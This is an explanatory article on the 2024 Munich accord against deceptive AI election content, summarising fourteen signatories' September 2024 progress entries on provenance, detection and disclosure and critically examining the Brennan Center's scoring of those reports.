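# The 2024 progress reports of companies that signed the Munich AI elections accord

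## The accord and its September 2024 progress page

The Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections ("the accord") is a voluntary agreement among technology companies. Twenty companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of politicians, officials and security experts, and seven more joined later. The signatories promised to take eight kinds of steps against AI-made audio, video and images that deceive voters, including telling the public what they were doing. In September 2024 the accord's website published a progress page where companies described their own work since the signing. Fourteen of the 27 signatories have an entry there.

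The signatories estimated that more than four billion people in over 40 countries could vote for their leaders in 2024. AI-made fakes had already appeared in campaigns. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024), an Associated Press report, describes two cases. In January 2024, someone used automated calls imitating President Joe Biden's voice to try to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election, fake audio of a liberal candidate discussing how to rig the vote spread widely on social media as if it were real.

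### Who signed

The launch announcement, reposted by the image-verification company Truepic (2024), lists the first 20 signatories. Five build generative AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection AI, the image-model maker Stability AI and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Five run social platforms: Meta, TikTok, Snap, LinkedIn and X. The rest are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Adobe, the security firms McAfee and Trend Micro, the chip designer Arm, Truepic, and Nota, which sells AI tools to newsrooms. O'Brien and Swenson reported that X's signing was a surprise because Elon Musk had sharply cut its content-moderation teams. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, did not sign.

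An early version of the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* lists 25 signatories. Five of them joined after the signing in Munich: the security company Gen, the code-hosting site GitHub, South Korea's LG AI Research, the data-storage company NetApp, and TrueMedia, a nonprofit that offered free deepfake detection. The conference's final list, *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, adds Intuit, which owns the email-marketing service Mailchimp, and the advertising-technology company Zefr, for a total of 27. The conference gave no joining dates for these seven, but the count had reached 27 by 18 September 2024, when Senator Mark Warner cited it at a hearing (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Warner spoke as if all 27 had signed in Munich, and some later accounts repeat this.

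### What they promised

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines its central term, "deceptive AI election content", as convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake or alter how candidates, election officials or other key figures in an election look, sound or act, or that give voters false information about when, where or how they can lawfully vote.

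This definition leaves out text, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that types the wrong polling date, though it does cover a cloned voice that announces it. The Brennan Center (2024), a policy institute at New York University's law school, objected to the omission because people had already used chatbots to spread election misinformation. The signatories also left out "cheapfakes", manipulations made without AI, though they acknowledged that these can do the same damage. They exempted research models and demos, as well as products meant mainly for business customers. That last exemption may leave little for the accord to cover at a company like NetApp.

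The eight commitments, in condensed form, are these:

1. Technology: support tools that identify realistic AI-made images or certify where content came from, keep investing in such tools, and work toward machine-readable marks on AI-made media.
2. Model assessment: study how people could misuse the company's own models to make deceptive election content.
3. Detection: seek to find such content on the company's own platforms when it is meant for the public and could pass as real.
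4. Response: seek to deal appropriately with what the company finds, with regard for free expression and safety.
5. Industry cooperation: share good practice, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals when incidents happen.
6. Transparency: tell the public how the company addresses deceptive election content.
7. Civil society engagement: keep talking to a range of outside groups, academics and other experts.
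8. Public awareness: support efforts to help people recognize and withstand such content.

Seven broader goals precede the commitments. The signatories did not pair the two lists, but the wording lines up roughly as follows.

| Goal | What it aims at | Closest commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Reasonable precautions against the making of deceptive content | 1, 2 |
| Provenance | Signals that identify where content came from | 1 |
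| Detection | Attempts to spot deceptive or authenticated content | 3 |
| Responsive protection | Swift and proportionate reactions to incidents | 4, 5 |
| Evaluation | Learning together from experience and outcomes | 5, 7 (in part) |
| Public awareness | Media literacy and self-protection for citizens | 8 |
| Resilience | Defensive tools, literacy programs and other resources | 5, 8 |

The accord's commitments match its goals least closely on evaluation. The companies agreed to examine their models (commitment 2) and to share practice and listen to experts (commitments 5 and 7), but none of the eight commitments is to find out whether their measures worked. The accord also has a commitment on transparency but no matching goal.

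### The technical terms

Much of the accord, and of what companies later reported under it, concerns ways to tell where media came from. Provenance is information about an item's origin and any later edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, maintains an open technical standard for recording this information and signing it cryptographically. Content Credentials are the records that accompany a file under that standard. Google's Kent Walker described them at the September hearing as "tamper-evident metadata", meaning that software can tell if someone has altered the record.

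Someone can still remove the record entirely. The Brennan Center called C2PA marks on images "trivially easy to remove in seconds". A watermark is a visible or hidden signal in the picture or sound itself, and Google designed its SynthID watermark to survive attempts at removal. A classifier is a program that examines content and estimates whether it belongs to some category, such as AI-made speech. It doesn't need a mark, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives. The signatories conceded in the accord that no combination of these methods would remove the risk.

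### How the wording limits the promises

Few of the commitments are specific enough for a company to break, though the announcement called them "eight specific commitments". Companies committed to "seeking to" detect and address deceptive content, "working toward" machine-readable marks, and "exploring pathways" to share tools. The concrete measures mostly appear as examples. Work on technology "could include" classifiers or watermarks, detection "might include" a way for the public to report fakes, and companies could provide transparency, "for instance", by publishing a policy.

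A platform that found a fake video of a candidate could label it, leave it up and still comply with the accord. O'Brien and Swenson noted on the day of the signing that the companies had not committed to ban or remove deepfakes. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told Governing, a magazine on state and local government, "Seeking is one thing, doing is another." Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, defended the flexibility, saying that each company "quite rightly" had its own content policies and that the accord was not meant to put everyone in a straitjacket. O'Brien and Swenson thought the vagueness had probably helped to bring in such a varied group. That seems right, since it is hard to imagine X and Adobe agreeing on a common removal rule.

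Some of the accord's wording is firmer than the rest. *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (Brennan Center, 2025), which scored the companies' reports, treats phrases such as "by sharing best practices" as binding, but not "this might include" or "for instance". "Binding" here describes only the grammar, since nobody could enforce any of the accord.

The commitments also apply only "where they are relevant" to each company's services, according to the announcement and the launch account by the Munich Security Conference (2024). This makes sense for a chip designer, which has no posts to moderate, but the signatories never set out which commitments applied to which company. If a commitment is missing from a report, an outsider cannot always tell whether the company neglected it or thought it irrelevant. The commitments also run only "through 2024".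 In a 2026 coalition letter, Verified Voting, a nonprofit concerned with election technology, asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections.

### Transparency without a reporting format

Commitment 6 is the basis for any public reporting, but it requires little. Its three examples are publishing policies on deceptive election content, giving updates on provenance research, and informing the public about other actions in line with the accord. A company could publish its policies once, in February, and claim to have kept the commitment.

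The signatories did not agree on a format, metrics or a deadline for reports. They did not say whether a company should report on each commitment, or whether it should give figures such as how many fakes it found and what it did with them. They also did not arrange for outside checks. The Munich Security Conference, which convened the signatories, coordinates and supports them but did not take on the role of auditor. Its events have included a discussion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a roundtable in Munich in February 2025, according to a later version of its progress page.

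The Brennan Center criticized the accord's lack of reporting requirements early, in a 2024 article that CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, credits to the center's Larry Norden and the scholar David Evan Harris. The two welcomed the accord and thought it could make a real difference if companies followed through, but they considered its greatest weakness to be that the public couldn't tell whether companies did. They called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" and said that companies had no duty to report progress and outsiders had no benchmarks to track it by. Half of the signatories had made similar promises to the Biden administration the summer before, and so little reporting had followed that Norden and Harris asked who could judge whether those promises had been kept. They warned that without better reporting, the accord might prove to be "PR window-dressing".

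They asked for monthly reports at a minimum, and spelled out the contents:

- new policies on AI and elections, and what the company had done to enforce them;
- investment in identifying and marking AI-made material, with the number of full-time staff and the money spent;
- results of risk assessments of the company's models, especially openly released ones;
- how much AI-made content it had removed, how often it had blocked users from making election content, and under which policies;
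- any use of its systems by state actors or by mercenaries with a record of election interference;
- the number of moderators and investigators, and which languages they spoke;
- steps and spending on public awareness;
- its dealings with civil society groups and experts.

The list went well beyond what the companies had signed, so a report can fall short of it without breaching the accord. But the list does set out the kind of detail an outsider would need to judge the companies' work. Norden made a more modest request in comments to Governing, asking whether companies would report at least quarterly on what they were doing and how much they were investing.

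### The progress page

The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* is a single web page that presents companies' progress on the eight commitments from the signing in February 2024 to September 2024. The entries share no common structure. Google grouped its account under commitments 1 to 4 and 5 to 7. ElevenLabs wrote several hundred words under four headings of its own, and Nota wrote three sentences. One entry doesn't name its company, but the Brennan Center (2025) identifies it as Anthropic's in the workbook where it scored the reports.

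The companies also wrote their entries at different times, some apparently weeks apart. Truepic wrote that Venezuela's election, held on 28 July, took place "last month", so its entry seems to date from August. Meta mentioned a step it had taken in September and a change to its labels "starting this week". All the entries date from late summer, before the US election on 5 November.

| | Signed at launch | Joined later |
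|---|---|---|
| Entry (14) | Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, LinkedIn, McAfee, Meta, Microsoft, Nota, OpenAI, TikTok, Truepic | GitHub, LG AI Research |
| No entry (13) | Amazon, Arm, IBM, Inflection AI, Snap, Stability AI, Trend Micro, X | Gen, Intuit, NetApp, TrueMedia, Zefr |

Twelve of the 20 launch signatories posted entries, as did two of the seven companies that signed later. The 14 entries come from 12 corporate groups because Microsoft owns LinkedIn and GitHub. Companies without an entry include two large social platforms, X and Snap, and Stability AI, whose image models anyone can download. A company without an entry may still have acted. Amazon, for example, has no entry but described its work in a letter to Senator Warner.

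Two versions of the page survive, and only one has all 14 entries. The other, stored as the AI Elections Accord's *Progress by company*, has 13 and lacks the ElevenLabs entry. This shorter copy has two conflicting storage dates, 19 September 2024 and 21 September 2025, so it doesn't show when the ElevenLabs entry was added or whether it was missing for a time. Nota's pre-election summary, *Update on the AI Elections Accord* (2024), does not mention ElevenLabs, but it also omits Anthropic, TikTok and several other companies whose entries are in both copies. The Brennan Center scored an ElevenLabs progress update in its February 2025 workbook, so the entry was on the page by then.

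The Brennan Center's accompanying analysis, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), puts the share of signatories that reported on the website at less than half, but 14 of 27 is 52 percent. Leaving out ElevenLabs would lower the count to 13, which is less than half, but the same analysis lists ElevenLabs as having reported on all three occasions that the center examined.

Signatories were asked for these updates through the accord's website, but the Brennan Center could not establish when. No other company updates from 2024 have been found there. The commitments ran to the end of December, but the site has no company updates covering the last three months, which included the final weeks of the US campaign and the vote.

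## What the companies said they had done

Provenance was the most common subject in the companies' accounts. Ten of the 14 companies wrote in their entries on the AI Elections Accord progress page that they used the C2PA standard, belonged to the coalition behind it, or both. The other four, Anthropic, GitHub, LG AI Research and McAfee, wrote mainly about usage policies, model testing, AI education and deepfake detection.

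### Prevention and model testing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, reported that it updated its usage policy in May 2024 to more clearly ban election interference, false information about candidates or election laws, and political campaigning or lobbying. It also said it had tested its models before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, France, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In a separate account, the company said it had done more than a dozen rounds of such testing with outside policy experts.

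*Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024), a June blog post, describes Anthropic's testing method. Experts ask the model each question several times. They start with what an ordinary voter might ask, such as which forms of ID Ohio accepts, and move on to deliberate attempts at misuse. In early testing, an older version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated answers about voter registration and voting requirements, and Anthropic drew up about ten remedies.

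To test on a larger scale, Anthropic had a language model write hundreds of similar questions. One set contained more than 700 questions about running EU elections, and reviewers found 89 percent of a random sample of 64 relevant. Anthropic then used automated tests to measure two remedies. After it added Claude's knowledge cutoff date to the model's standing instructions, it reported a 47.2 percent improvement in how the model referred to that date. It also reported that extra training made the model refer people to authoritative sources 10.4 percent more often. The second comparison was between Claude 2 and the newer Claude 3 Opus, so the extra training may not explain the whole difference. These tests were of written answers, which the accord does not cover. In 2026 Anthropic was still running election tests, using 600 prompts.

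ElevenLabs sells voice cloning, which the accord covers. The company said it prohibited users from impersonating political candidates and was expanding automated tools to stop people from cloning the voices of major candidates and other political figures. Its rules also banned political advertising, voter suppression and disruption of elections. Only users who had verified their accounts with contact and billing details could clone voices. ElevenLabs said it could trace a recording to the account that made it, and that penalties ranged from a warning to a ban or a report to the authorities.

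OpenAI wrote that it trained its systems to reject requests for images of real people. It also banned using its tools for political campaigning, impersonating officials or misrepresenting how voting works. Google said it had restricted answers to election-related queries in many of its consumer AI products and had begun "AI-Assisted Red Teaming", in which AI helps search for a system's weaknesses. It also cited its prohibited-use policy and its model cards, which are short public documents about individual models. Meta reported "extensive red teaming exercises" with internal and external experts, and an update to LlamaGuard, its openly available tool for moderating content.

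GitHub hosts software that other people write, including tools for making or detecting fakes. In April 2024 it changed its acceptable-use policies to cover tools for creating disinformation or nonconsensual sexual images. It said it was trying to stop abuse without blocking legitimate research. GitHub reported that it had since acted against projects that were designed for such abuse or encouraged it.

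### How a credential travels from an image generator to a label

OpenAI wrote that it had begun adding C2PA metadata to all images that people created or edited with DALL·E 3, its image model at the time. Adobe wrote that it applied Content Credentials to images from Firefly, its family of generative models. LinkedIn and TikTok said they could read these credentials and label the images. A voter sees such a label only if the generator attaches the credential correctly, any program in between preserves it, and the platform reads it.

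When the generator makes the file, it records that the image is new and AI-generated, along with details such as the tool and the time, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). It then signs this record cryptographically and embeds it in the file. The record also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's data. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, every record needs a link of this kind to its file so that software can detect later changes to the image.

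If the user then uploads the file to LinkedIn or TikTok, software that supports the standard can find the record, recalculate the hash and check the signature. If they match and the record lists AI as the source, the platform can label the image without guessing from its appearance. C2PA now calls a credential "valid" if nobody has tampered with it and "trusted" if the signer is also on the coalition's list, but neither term means that the scene in the picture is real.

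On LinkedIn, the label is a small "Cr" icon on the image or video. Members can click it to see the media's origin and history, and whether AI created or edited it. Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*, which summarizes a case study from Microsoft, says that engineers had to choose which technical details would help people, and that small changes in wording could affect how users understood them.

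TikTok announced its automatic labels on 9 May in *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024). Fortune (2024) named Adobe and OpenAI among the companies whose AI content TikTok would recognize. TikTok said that by September it had also started attaching Content Credentials to content on its own service. The credentials stay with a video when someone downloads it, so other platforms can read them. TikTok described itself as the first video-sharing or social media platform to begin using the technology. LinkedIn later told the Brennan Center that it was the first major platform to display Content Credentials.

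When someone edits an image in a program that supports the standard, the program can add the edit to the image's existing history. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives an example in which a user adds a Santa hat to a generated picture of a caterpillar. The updated credential lists the tool and the changes.

But the record is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't carry it, and some programs remove it when they export a file. C2PA notes that social media platforms commonly remove or corrupt metadata when they change an image's size or quality. An image without a credential could therefore be an ordinary photograph, the output of a generator that doesn't use the standard, or a screenshot of a DALL·E picture. OpenAI said that platforms and others who handle files needed to help preserve the metadata. TikTok expected automatic labels to increase only gradually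 at first, because it could label only content that came with credentials. MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling AI-Generated Content* reported that some AI-made content would slip through on LinkedIn.

Generators and platforms also have to use the same signals. In 2026 IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, described images from Meta's AI that Instagram recognized as AI-made but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had marked them with a different kind of metadata.

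Software can recover a lost record by using a watermark in the image to look up a copy stored elsewhere. C2PA recommends combining the signed record with watermarks and fingerprints. Fingerprints are codes calculated from the picture or sound that software can match even after small changes. OpenAI now puts both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark in the images it generates.

### Other work on provenance

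Google said it had extended its SynthID watermark to more of its generative tools and to text, audio, images and video. In 2024 SynthID was still used mainly in Google's own AI products. Google had also joined C2PA's steering committee, but was only "actively exploring" how to use Content Credentials in its advertising, search and YouTube services.

Meta said it had added an invisible watermark and a visible "Imagined with AI" label to photorealistic images from its own generator since 2023. In May 2024 it began labeling images from other companies' generators when it detected signals the industry had agreed on. Meta renamed the label "AI info", with a note on whether it came from such a signal or from the person who posted the image. Around the time of its entry, Meta was moving the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, while keeping it on the post itself for fully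 generated content.

Meta also released a method for more durable watermarks on AI images and a tool for detecting AI audio, which the Brennan Center identifies as Stable Signature and AudioSeal. Meta joined C2PA's steering committee on 5 September, according to the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024). OpenAI, which had joined in May, planned to add C2PA metadata to its video model, Sora, and had already built watermarks into Voice Engine, its model for imitating voices. Both models were then available only to small groups of testers.

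Nota's entry was also about provenance. The company said that in seven months it had signed up dozens of television stations, newspapers, radio stations and lifestyle magazines, all of which used its C2PA-compliant system for generating and tagging content.

Several companies also used credentials to vouch for authentic material. Truepic supplied phone camera software that attaches Content Credentials when someone takes a picture, and Microsoft included it in a set of tools for campaigns and newsrooms. A campaign could use the credentials to show that a picture was genuine if an opponent called it a fake. Microsoft described this work with campaigns and news organizations as a pilot. It also said it used Content Credentials in its Bing Image Creator.

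Truepic also gave the technology to election monitors from the Carter Center, a nonprofit, for Venezuela's vote in July 2024. Truepic said this was the center's first use of content provenance. It also said its technology had helped Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, verify the identities of more than 8,000 US candidates.

Adobe reported that it had worked with the US party conventions to put credentials on official campaign material. Photoshop, Lightroom and other Adobe programs let users attach credentials to their own work, and the company had released an open-source video player that displays them. Adobe said it had also helped the Content Authenticity Initiative, which it co-founded to promote the standard, grow to more than 3,300 members.

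### Detection tools

ElevenLabs offered a public classifier that estimated whether an uploaded recording had been made with its tools. The classifier was not built to recognize AI speech from other companies' software. ElevenLabs also said it was sharing its models and methods with Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company whose clients include governments and large businesses.

OpenAI reported sharing a classifier for DALL·E 3 images with research labs and journalism nonprofits so that they could judge its usefulness. According to internal test results that OpenAI had published in May, the classifier recognized about 98 percent of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.5 percent of images that AI had not made. Cropping and compression made little difference, though other changes could reduce its accuracy. It also wrongly identified 5 to 10 percent of images from other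 companies' AI models as DALL·E 3 images. It did not flag the rest, so a negative result did not show that a picture was real.

McAfee launched its Deepfake Detector in August 2024. It runs in the browser and warns users when a video contains AI-generated audio. McAfee said it started with audio because its research had found that most deepfake videos relied mainly on fake audio to mislead people. The first version worked only on certain "AI PCs" and did not yet check images, so it could miss a video with altered images and genuine sound. McAfee planned to extend it to more devices and other kinds of deepfake.

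Microsoft said its AI for Good Lab had trained models to detect AI-generated or manipulated media. It said a partnership with TrueMedia gave governments, civil society groups and journalists access to free verification tools. It had also opened a portal where candidates, campaigns and election authorities could report suspected deepfakes of themselves, which it said let it respond quickly.

### Disclosure rules and responses

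Google, Meta and TikTok also relied on people to say when they had used AI. Their rules, as the companies described them on the AI Elections Accord page, were these:

| Company | Advertisers | People who post | What viewers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Must prominently disclose realistic synthetic content in election ads | YouTube creators must disclose realistic content that they have meaningfully altered or generated | A label in the video's description, with a more prominent one on the player for election-related content |
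| Meta | Since January 2024, must disclose photorealistic images or video and realistic audio in political and social-issue ads, in certain cases, if digital tools created or altered them | Must disclose photorealistic video and realistic audio that digital tools created or altered | An "AI info" label on posts, or added information on ads |
| TikTok | No rule in its entry | Since 2023, must label AI-generated content that contains realistic scenes | A label from the creator, or an automatic one for TikTok's own AI effects |

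Google said it was the first technology company to require election advertisers to disclose AI use, and that it had recently begun generating the disclosures itself for some YouTube ads. Meta said it kept information about each disclosed ad in a public library for seven years. It would reject an ad if it found that the advertiser had not disclosed AI use, and it could penalize repeated failures. According to the Brennan Center's summary of TikTok's letter to Senator Warner, TikTok did not need a separate rule on political ads because it did not allow them.

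In its September entry, TikTok wrote that more than 37 million creators had used the labeling tool it introduced in 2023. It had given the same figure in May, so the number was probably out of date.

The platforms also described rules against deceptive content itself, which people trying to mislead voters have little reason to label. TikTok had already banned AI content that falsely showed public officials making endorsements. It said it had tightened its policy to also ban misleading AI content that falsely showed a public figure receiving a political endorsement or being harassed or condemned. The new rules also covered fake crisis events and fakes that appeared to come from an authoritative source, such as a respected news organization. LinkedIn prohibited realistic media that showed people saying or doing things they had not, unless the post clearly disclosed that the media was fake.

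Meta said it removed content that broke its rules, whether a person or AI had made it. When its fact-checking partners rated something false or altered, Meta showed it lower in people's feeds and added information. Meta and OpenAI said they had acted against organized political manipulation. OpenAI said it had disrupted "several covert influence operations" and shared what it learned with governments, civil society groups and other companies.

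### Cooperation and outside advice

Google listed its work with the Partnership on AI and ML Commons, and its founding membership in the Frontier Model Forum, through which AI companies share safety practices. Meta said it had supported a glossary of ways to make AI media identifiable. ElevenLabs said it belonged to the AI Safety Institute Consortium of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and had taken part in White House work on AI audio. Adobe noted that a civil society organization led a C2PA working group on threats and harms.

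Anthropic said it had briefed European Commission staff before the EU elections in June, informed US state and federal policymakers of its work, and been in touch with civil society groups. TikTok had set up a US Elections Integrity Advisory Group of experts in subjects such as AI, violent extremism and voter protection.

Two companies, ElevenLabs and OpenAI, supported the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan bill to ban materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates in political ads. OpenAI also endorsed a California bill on provenance standards and the No FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses.

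### Public awareness and resilience

Microsoft gave the most figures for public education. It reported more than 150 training sessions for people in politics, with over 4,700 participants in 23 countries. Its awareness campaigns outside the United States, including one with the slogan "Check, Recheck, Vote", had reached more than 350 million people and drawn almost three million engagements. A US campaign that had only just begun had reached over six million people and drawn more than 30,000 engagements. By these figures, fewer than one in 100 people reached had interacted with the material. Microsoft's entry refers to 350 million people, but the Brennan Center recorded the figure as "impressions", which can count the same person several times.

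Microsoft and OpenAI also started a $2 million fund for AI education in May 2024. The recipients included a program for older adults run by AARP, the US organization for people over 50; International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy; and the Partnership on AI. Microsoft also listed C2PA as a recipient. OpenAI worked with the US National Association of Secretaries of State and the European Parliament so that ChatGPT would direct people to official websites when they asked about voter registration or polling places.

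TikTok published a guide to harmful misinformation and made media-literacy material with advice from MediaWise, a program of the Poynter Institute for journalism, and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. As of May, TikTok planned 12 MediaWise videos for the year. It also supported an AI-literacy project of the National Association for Media Literacy Education and opened an online hub about its US election work, including its removal of AI content.

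Other companies described smaller or more general efforts. Adobe supported a media-literacy curriculum for students. McAfee launched a website about deepfakes and AI scams and published articles on specific election fakes. Google supported the Global Fact Check Fund and media-literacy programs.

LG AI Research described general AI education. Its LG Discovery Lab and AI Aimers programs taught young people about the ethical use of AI, and it was developing an AI ethics curriculum with UNESCO for worldwide release by 2026. The rest of its entry was about ChatEXAONE, an assistant for LG Group employees launched in August 2024. LG argued that because ChatEXAONE cites its sources, it promotes trust and so supports the accord's aims. But the accord exempts models meant mainly for business use, and LG described no use of the assistant in an election.

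## How complete and specific the reports were

The signatories had not agreed on a way to compare their reports, which appear on the same page and include LG AI Research's description of an office assistant and Microsoft's attendance figures for 150 training sessions. In February 2025 the Brennan Center provided a way to compare them by rating what each company had written against each of the eight commitments.

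### The Brennan Center's method

The Brennan Center rated a commitment "met" if a company's claims covered all of it and included many specific actions. In practice, it compared the claims with the example actions in the accord and gave full credit to companies that reported most of them. It rated a commitment "partially met" if a company offered some evidence but too little detail. Google, for example, got partial credit for public awareness because it wrote that it supported media-literacy efforts but didn't describe them.

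The center used "not applicable" when a company said a commitment did not apply to its business, or when the company's products gave it no reasonable way to fulfill the commitment.

The scorers read only the companies' own text and the pages it linked to, and they accepted every claim as true. The center's rating of "met", in full "commitment met per self-report", therefore means only that a company described enough activity.

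The center was also stricter about commitments whose wording it considered binding, such as the one on industry cooperation, than about those for which the accord only gave examples, such as the one on transparency.

The lowest rating is the easiest to misread because, by the center's own count, it reflects missing information rather than a finding that a company did nothing. The center calls it "Commitment not met or no information provided" in its appendix but shortens this to "Commitment not met" in the workbook. Across the three sets of company reports it examined, the center attributed 65.5 percent of these ratings to companies that submitted nothing and 34.5 percent to companies that left a commitment out of their report.

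In the Brennan Center workbook, 45 of the 46 "not met" ratings for the 14 entries on the progress page carry the note "Not addressed". The exception is LG's rating for civil society engagement. LG had cited its AI ethics course with UNESCO, and the center noted that the course was not out yet.

### The scores

The table shows the center's ratings of the progress page alone, without the letters and emails that it also scored.

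| Company | 1. Technology | 2. Model assessment | 3. Detection | 4. Response | 5. Industry cooperation | 6. Transparency | 7. Civil society | 8. Public awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partial |
| ElevenLabs | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partial | Met | Not met |
| Meta | Met | Partial | Met | Met | Met | Met | Partial | Not met |
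| OpenAI | Met | Not met | Partial | Met | Partial | Met | Met | Met |
| TikTok | Met | Not met | Partial | Met | Not met | Met | Partial | Met |
| Microsoft | Met | Not met | Met | Not met | Met | Not met | Partial | Met |
| Anthropic | Not met | Met | Partial | Met | Not met | Met | Partial | Not met |
| Adobe | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met | Partial | Met |
| Truepic | Met | N/A | Not met | N/A | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
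| McAfee | N/A | N/A | Met | N/A | Not met | N/A | Not met | Met |
| LinkedIn | Met | Not met | Not met | Partial | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| GitHub | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| LG AI Research | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partial | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partial |
| Nota | Partial | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
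| **Companies with "met"** | **9** | **3** | **5** | **7** | **6** | **5** | **4** | **5** |

Of the 112 ratings, 44 are "met", 16 are "partially met", 46 are "not met" and six are "not applicable". Companies earned full credit in 42 percent of the applicable ratings and at least partial credit in 57 percent.

Google did best, with seven commitments met and one partially met. GitHub and Nota each got credit on a single commitment, and Nota's was only partial. A company can score low because its business is narrow or its entry is short, not only because it made little effort.

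Companies did best on technology, where nine got full credit, mostly for their work on provenance. Model assessment was the largest gap. Three companies got full credit, one got partial credit and eight did not address it. Those eight include OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe, whose entries did not describe how they had assessed their image generators for election risks.

Civil society engagement received the most partial ratings, with five. Companies tended to mention contacts without explaining what they had discussed or changed as a result. Anthropic, for instance, wrote that it had "been in touch with" US civil society groups.

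### Uneven ratings

Google and Meta made similar claims about testing their models. Google wrote that it had begun AI-assisted red-teaming, and Meta wrote that it ran extensive exercises with internal and external experts. Neither tied the tests to elections. The Brennan Center nevertheless rated Google "met" and Meta "partially met", saying that Meta gave no details of red-teaming for deceptive election content. It also gave ElevenLabs full credit for monitoring what its users made and removing violations, which is content moderation rather than model testing. Only Anthropic clearly described testing models for election risks, and its published results were for written answers, which the accord doesn't cover.

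LinkedIn and TikTok both reported reading Content Credentials and labeling the files that carried them. The accord gives reading such identifiers as an example of detection. The center gave TikTok partial credit for detection but recorded that LinkedIn had not addressed it.

LinkedIn also lost credit on response because its measures were not specific to elections. GitHub's policy on disinformation tools was not specific to elections either, but it earned "met". When the center rated the same policy in a letter to Senator Warner, it gave only partial credit for that reason. GitHub's entry added that the company had acted against offending projects, which may explain the higher rating.

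The center also applied "not applicable" inconsistently. It gave McAfee that rating on the technology commitment, although the accord names classifiers as an example and McAfee had just launched one. GitHub wrote that it was not an "AI-powered media generating platform", but the center still rated it "not met" on model assessment. The center rated the transparency commitment "not applicable" for McAfee but not for Truepic, although neither company ran a social platform or built generative models.

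The center seems to have misread one entry. It said it was unclear whether the experts on TikTok's election advisory group came from inside or outside the company, and that the entry did not mention civil society. But TikTok had written that the group would provide "insights from outside of TikTok", and had named WITNESS, a human rights group, as an adviser on its educational material.

The center's transparency ratings have a larger problem. The AI Elections Accord's examples for this commitment include "informing the public about other actions taken in line with these commitments". Any company that posted an entry had done this at least once, but the center rated seven of the 14 "not met". If posting an entry earned partial credit, the number of "not met" ratings would fall from 46 to 39. The center's workbook also lists publishing removals of deceptive election content as a possible action,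 though the accord does not, and ElevenLabs missed full credit partly for not doing this.

The other corrections would mostly change single ratings. Technology would still rank first and model assessment last, with an even lower score. Some inconsistency is hard to avoid when people grade prose. In *But did they really?*, a study of company reports under an EU code on disinformation, Mündges and Park (2024) had two people score each section independently before the lead authors settled their disagreements. The Brennan Center described no comparable step.

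### Dates, election links and results

The ratings reward breadth, so a company can score well with a long list of old or general measures. It also helps to ask whether a company acted after signing in February 2024, whether the measure concerned elections, and whether the company reported a result or only an activity. Here is how seven claims from the AI Elections Accord progress page compare:

| Claim | After February 2024? | Specific to elections? | Result reported? |
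|---|---|---|---|
| Meta required disclosure of AI in political ads | No, January 2024 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic tested its models before major elections | Partly dated; it published its method in June | Yes | Only in general terms, with figures in a separate post |
| Microsoft trained more than 4,700 people | Unclear, "so far this year" | Yes | Attendance only |
| GitHub banned tools for making disinformation | Yes, April | No | It acted against projects but gave no number |
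| LG launched ChatEXAONE | Yes, August | No | No |
| Truepic equipped election monitors in Venezuela | Yes, July | Yes | No, only that monitors had the technology |
| ElevenLabs banned users after complaints | No date | No | Yes, but it gave no number |

Twelve of the 14 companies said that at least one of their measures came after the signing. The exceptions were Google and ElevenLabs, the two highest scorers. Google used words such as "recently" and "now", and ElevenLabs gave no dates for its measures, so their reports are among the least useful for telling what changed after the accord.

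Companies had some reason to include older work. They had promised to "continue" investing in provenance and talking to outside experts, and had said in the accord that they would build on earlier efforts. Meta's advertising rule was already in force when Meta signed, so it is not progress made under the accord, though it could easily have helped voters in 2024.

Four companies, GitHub, LG, LinkedIn and Nota, described no measure specific to elections, and they also earned the fewest "met" ratings. This matters less for LinkedIn's label, which applies to any AI-made image with credentials, including a fake picture of a candidate. LG's ChatEXAONE, an internal business tool of a kind the accord exempts, has a much weaker connection to elections. LG presented it as an example of technology that reduces the risk of deception, but the Brennan Center counted it under response instead and gave it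 partial credit, which seems generous.

The reports were weakest on results. No company gave a count of the deceptive election items it found, labeled or removed, and none gave an error rate for a detector. Most of the numbers they gave describe participation or reach, such as Adobe's 3,300 coalition members or TikTok's 37 million creators. Truepic's figure of more than 8,000 verified candidates is closer to a result, though it doesn't measure how many impersonations the checks prevented. OpenAI wrote that it had disrupted "several" influence operations.

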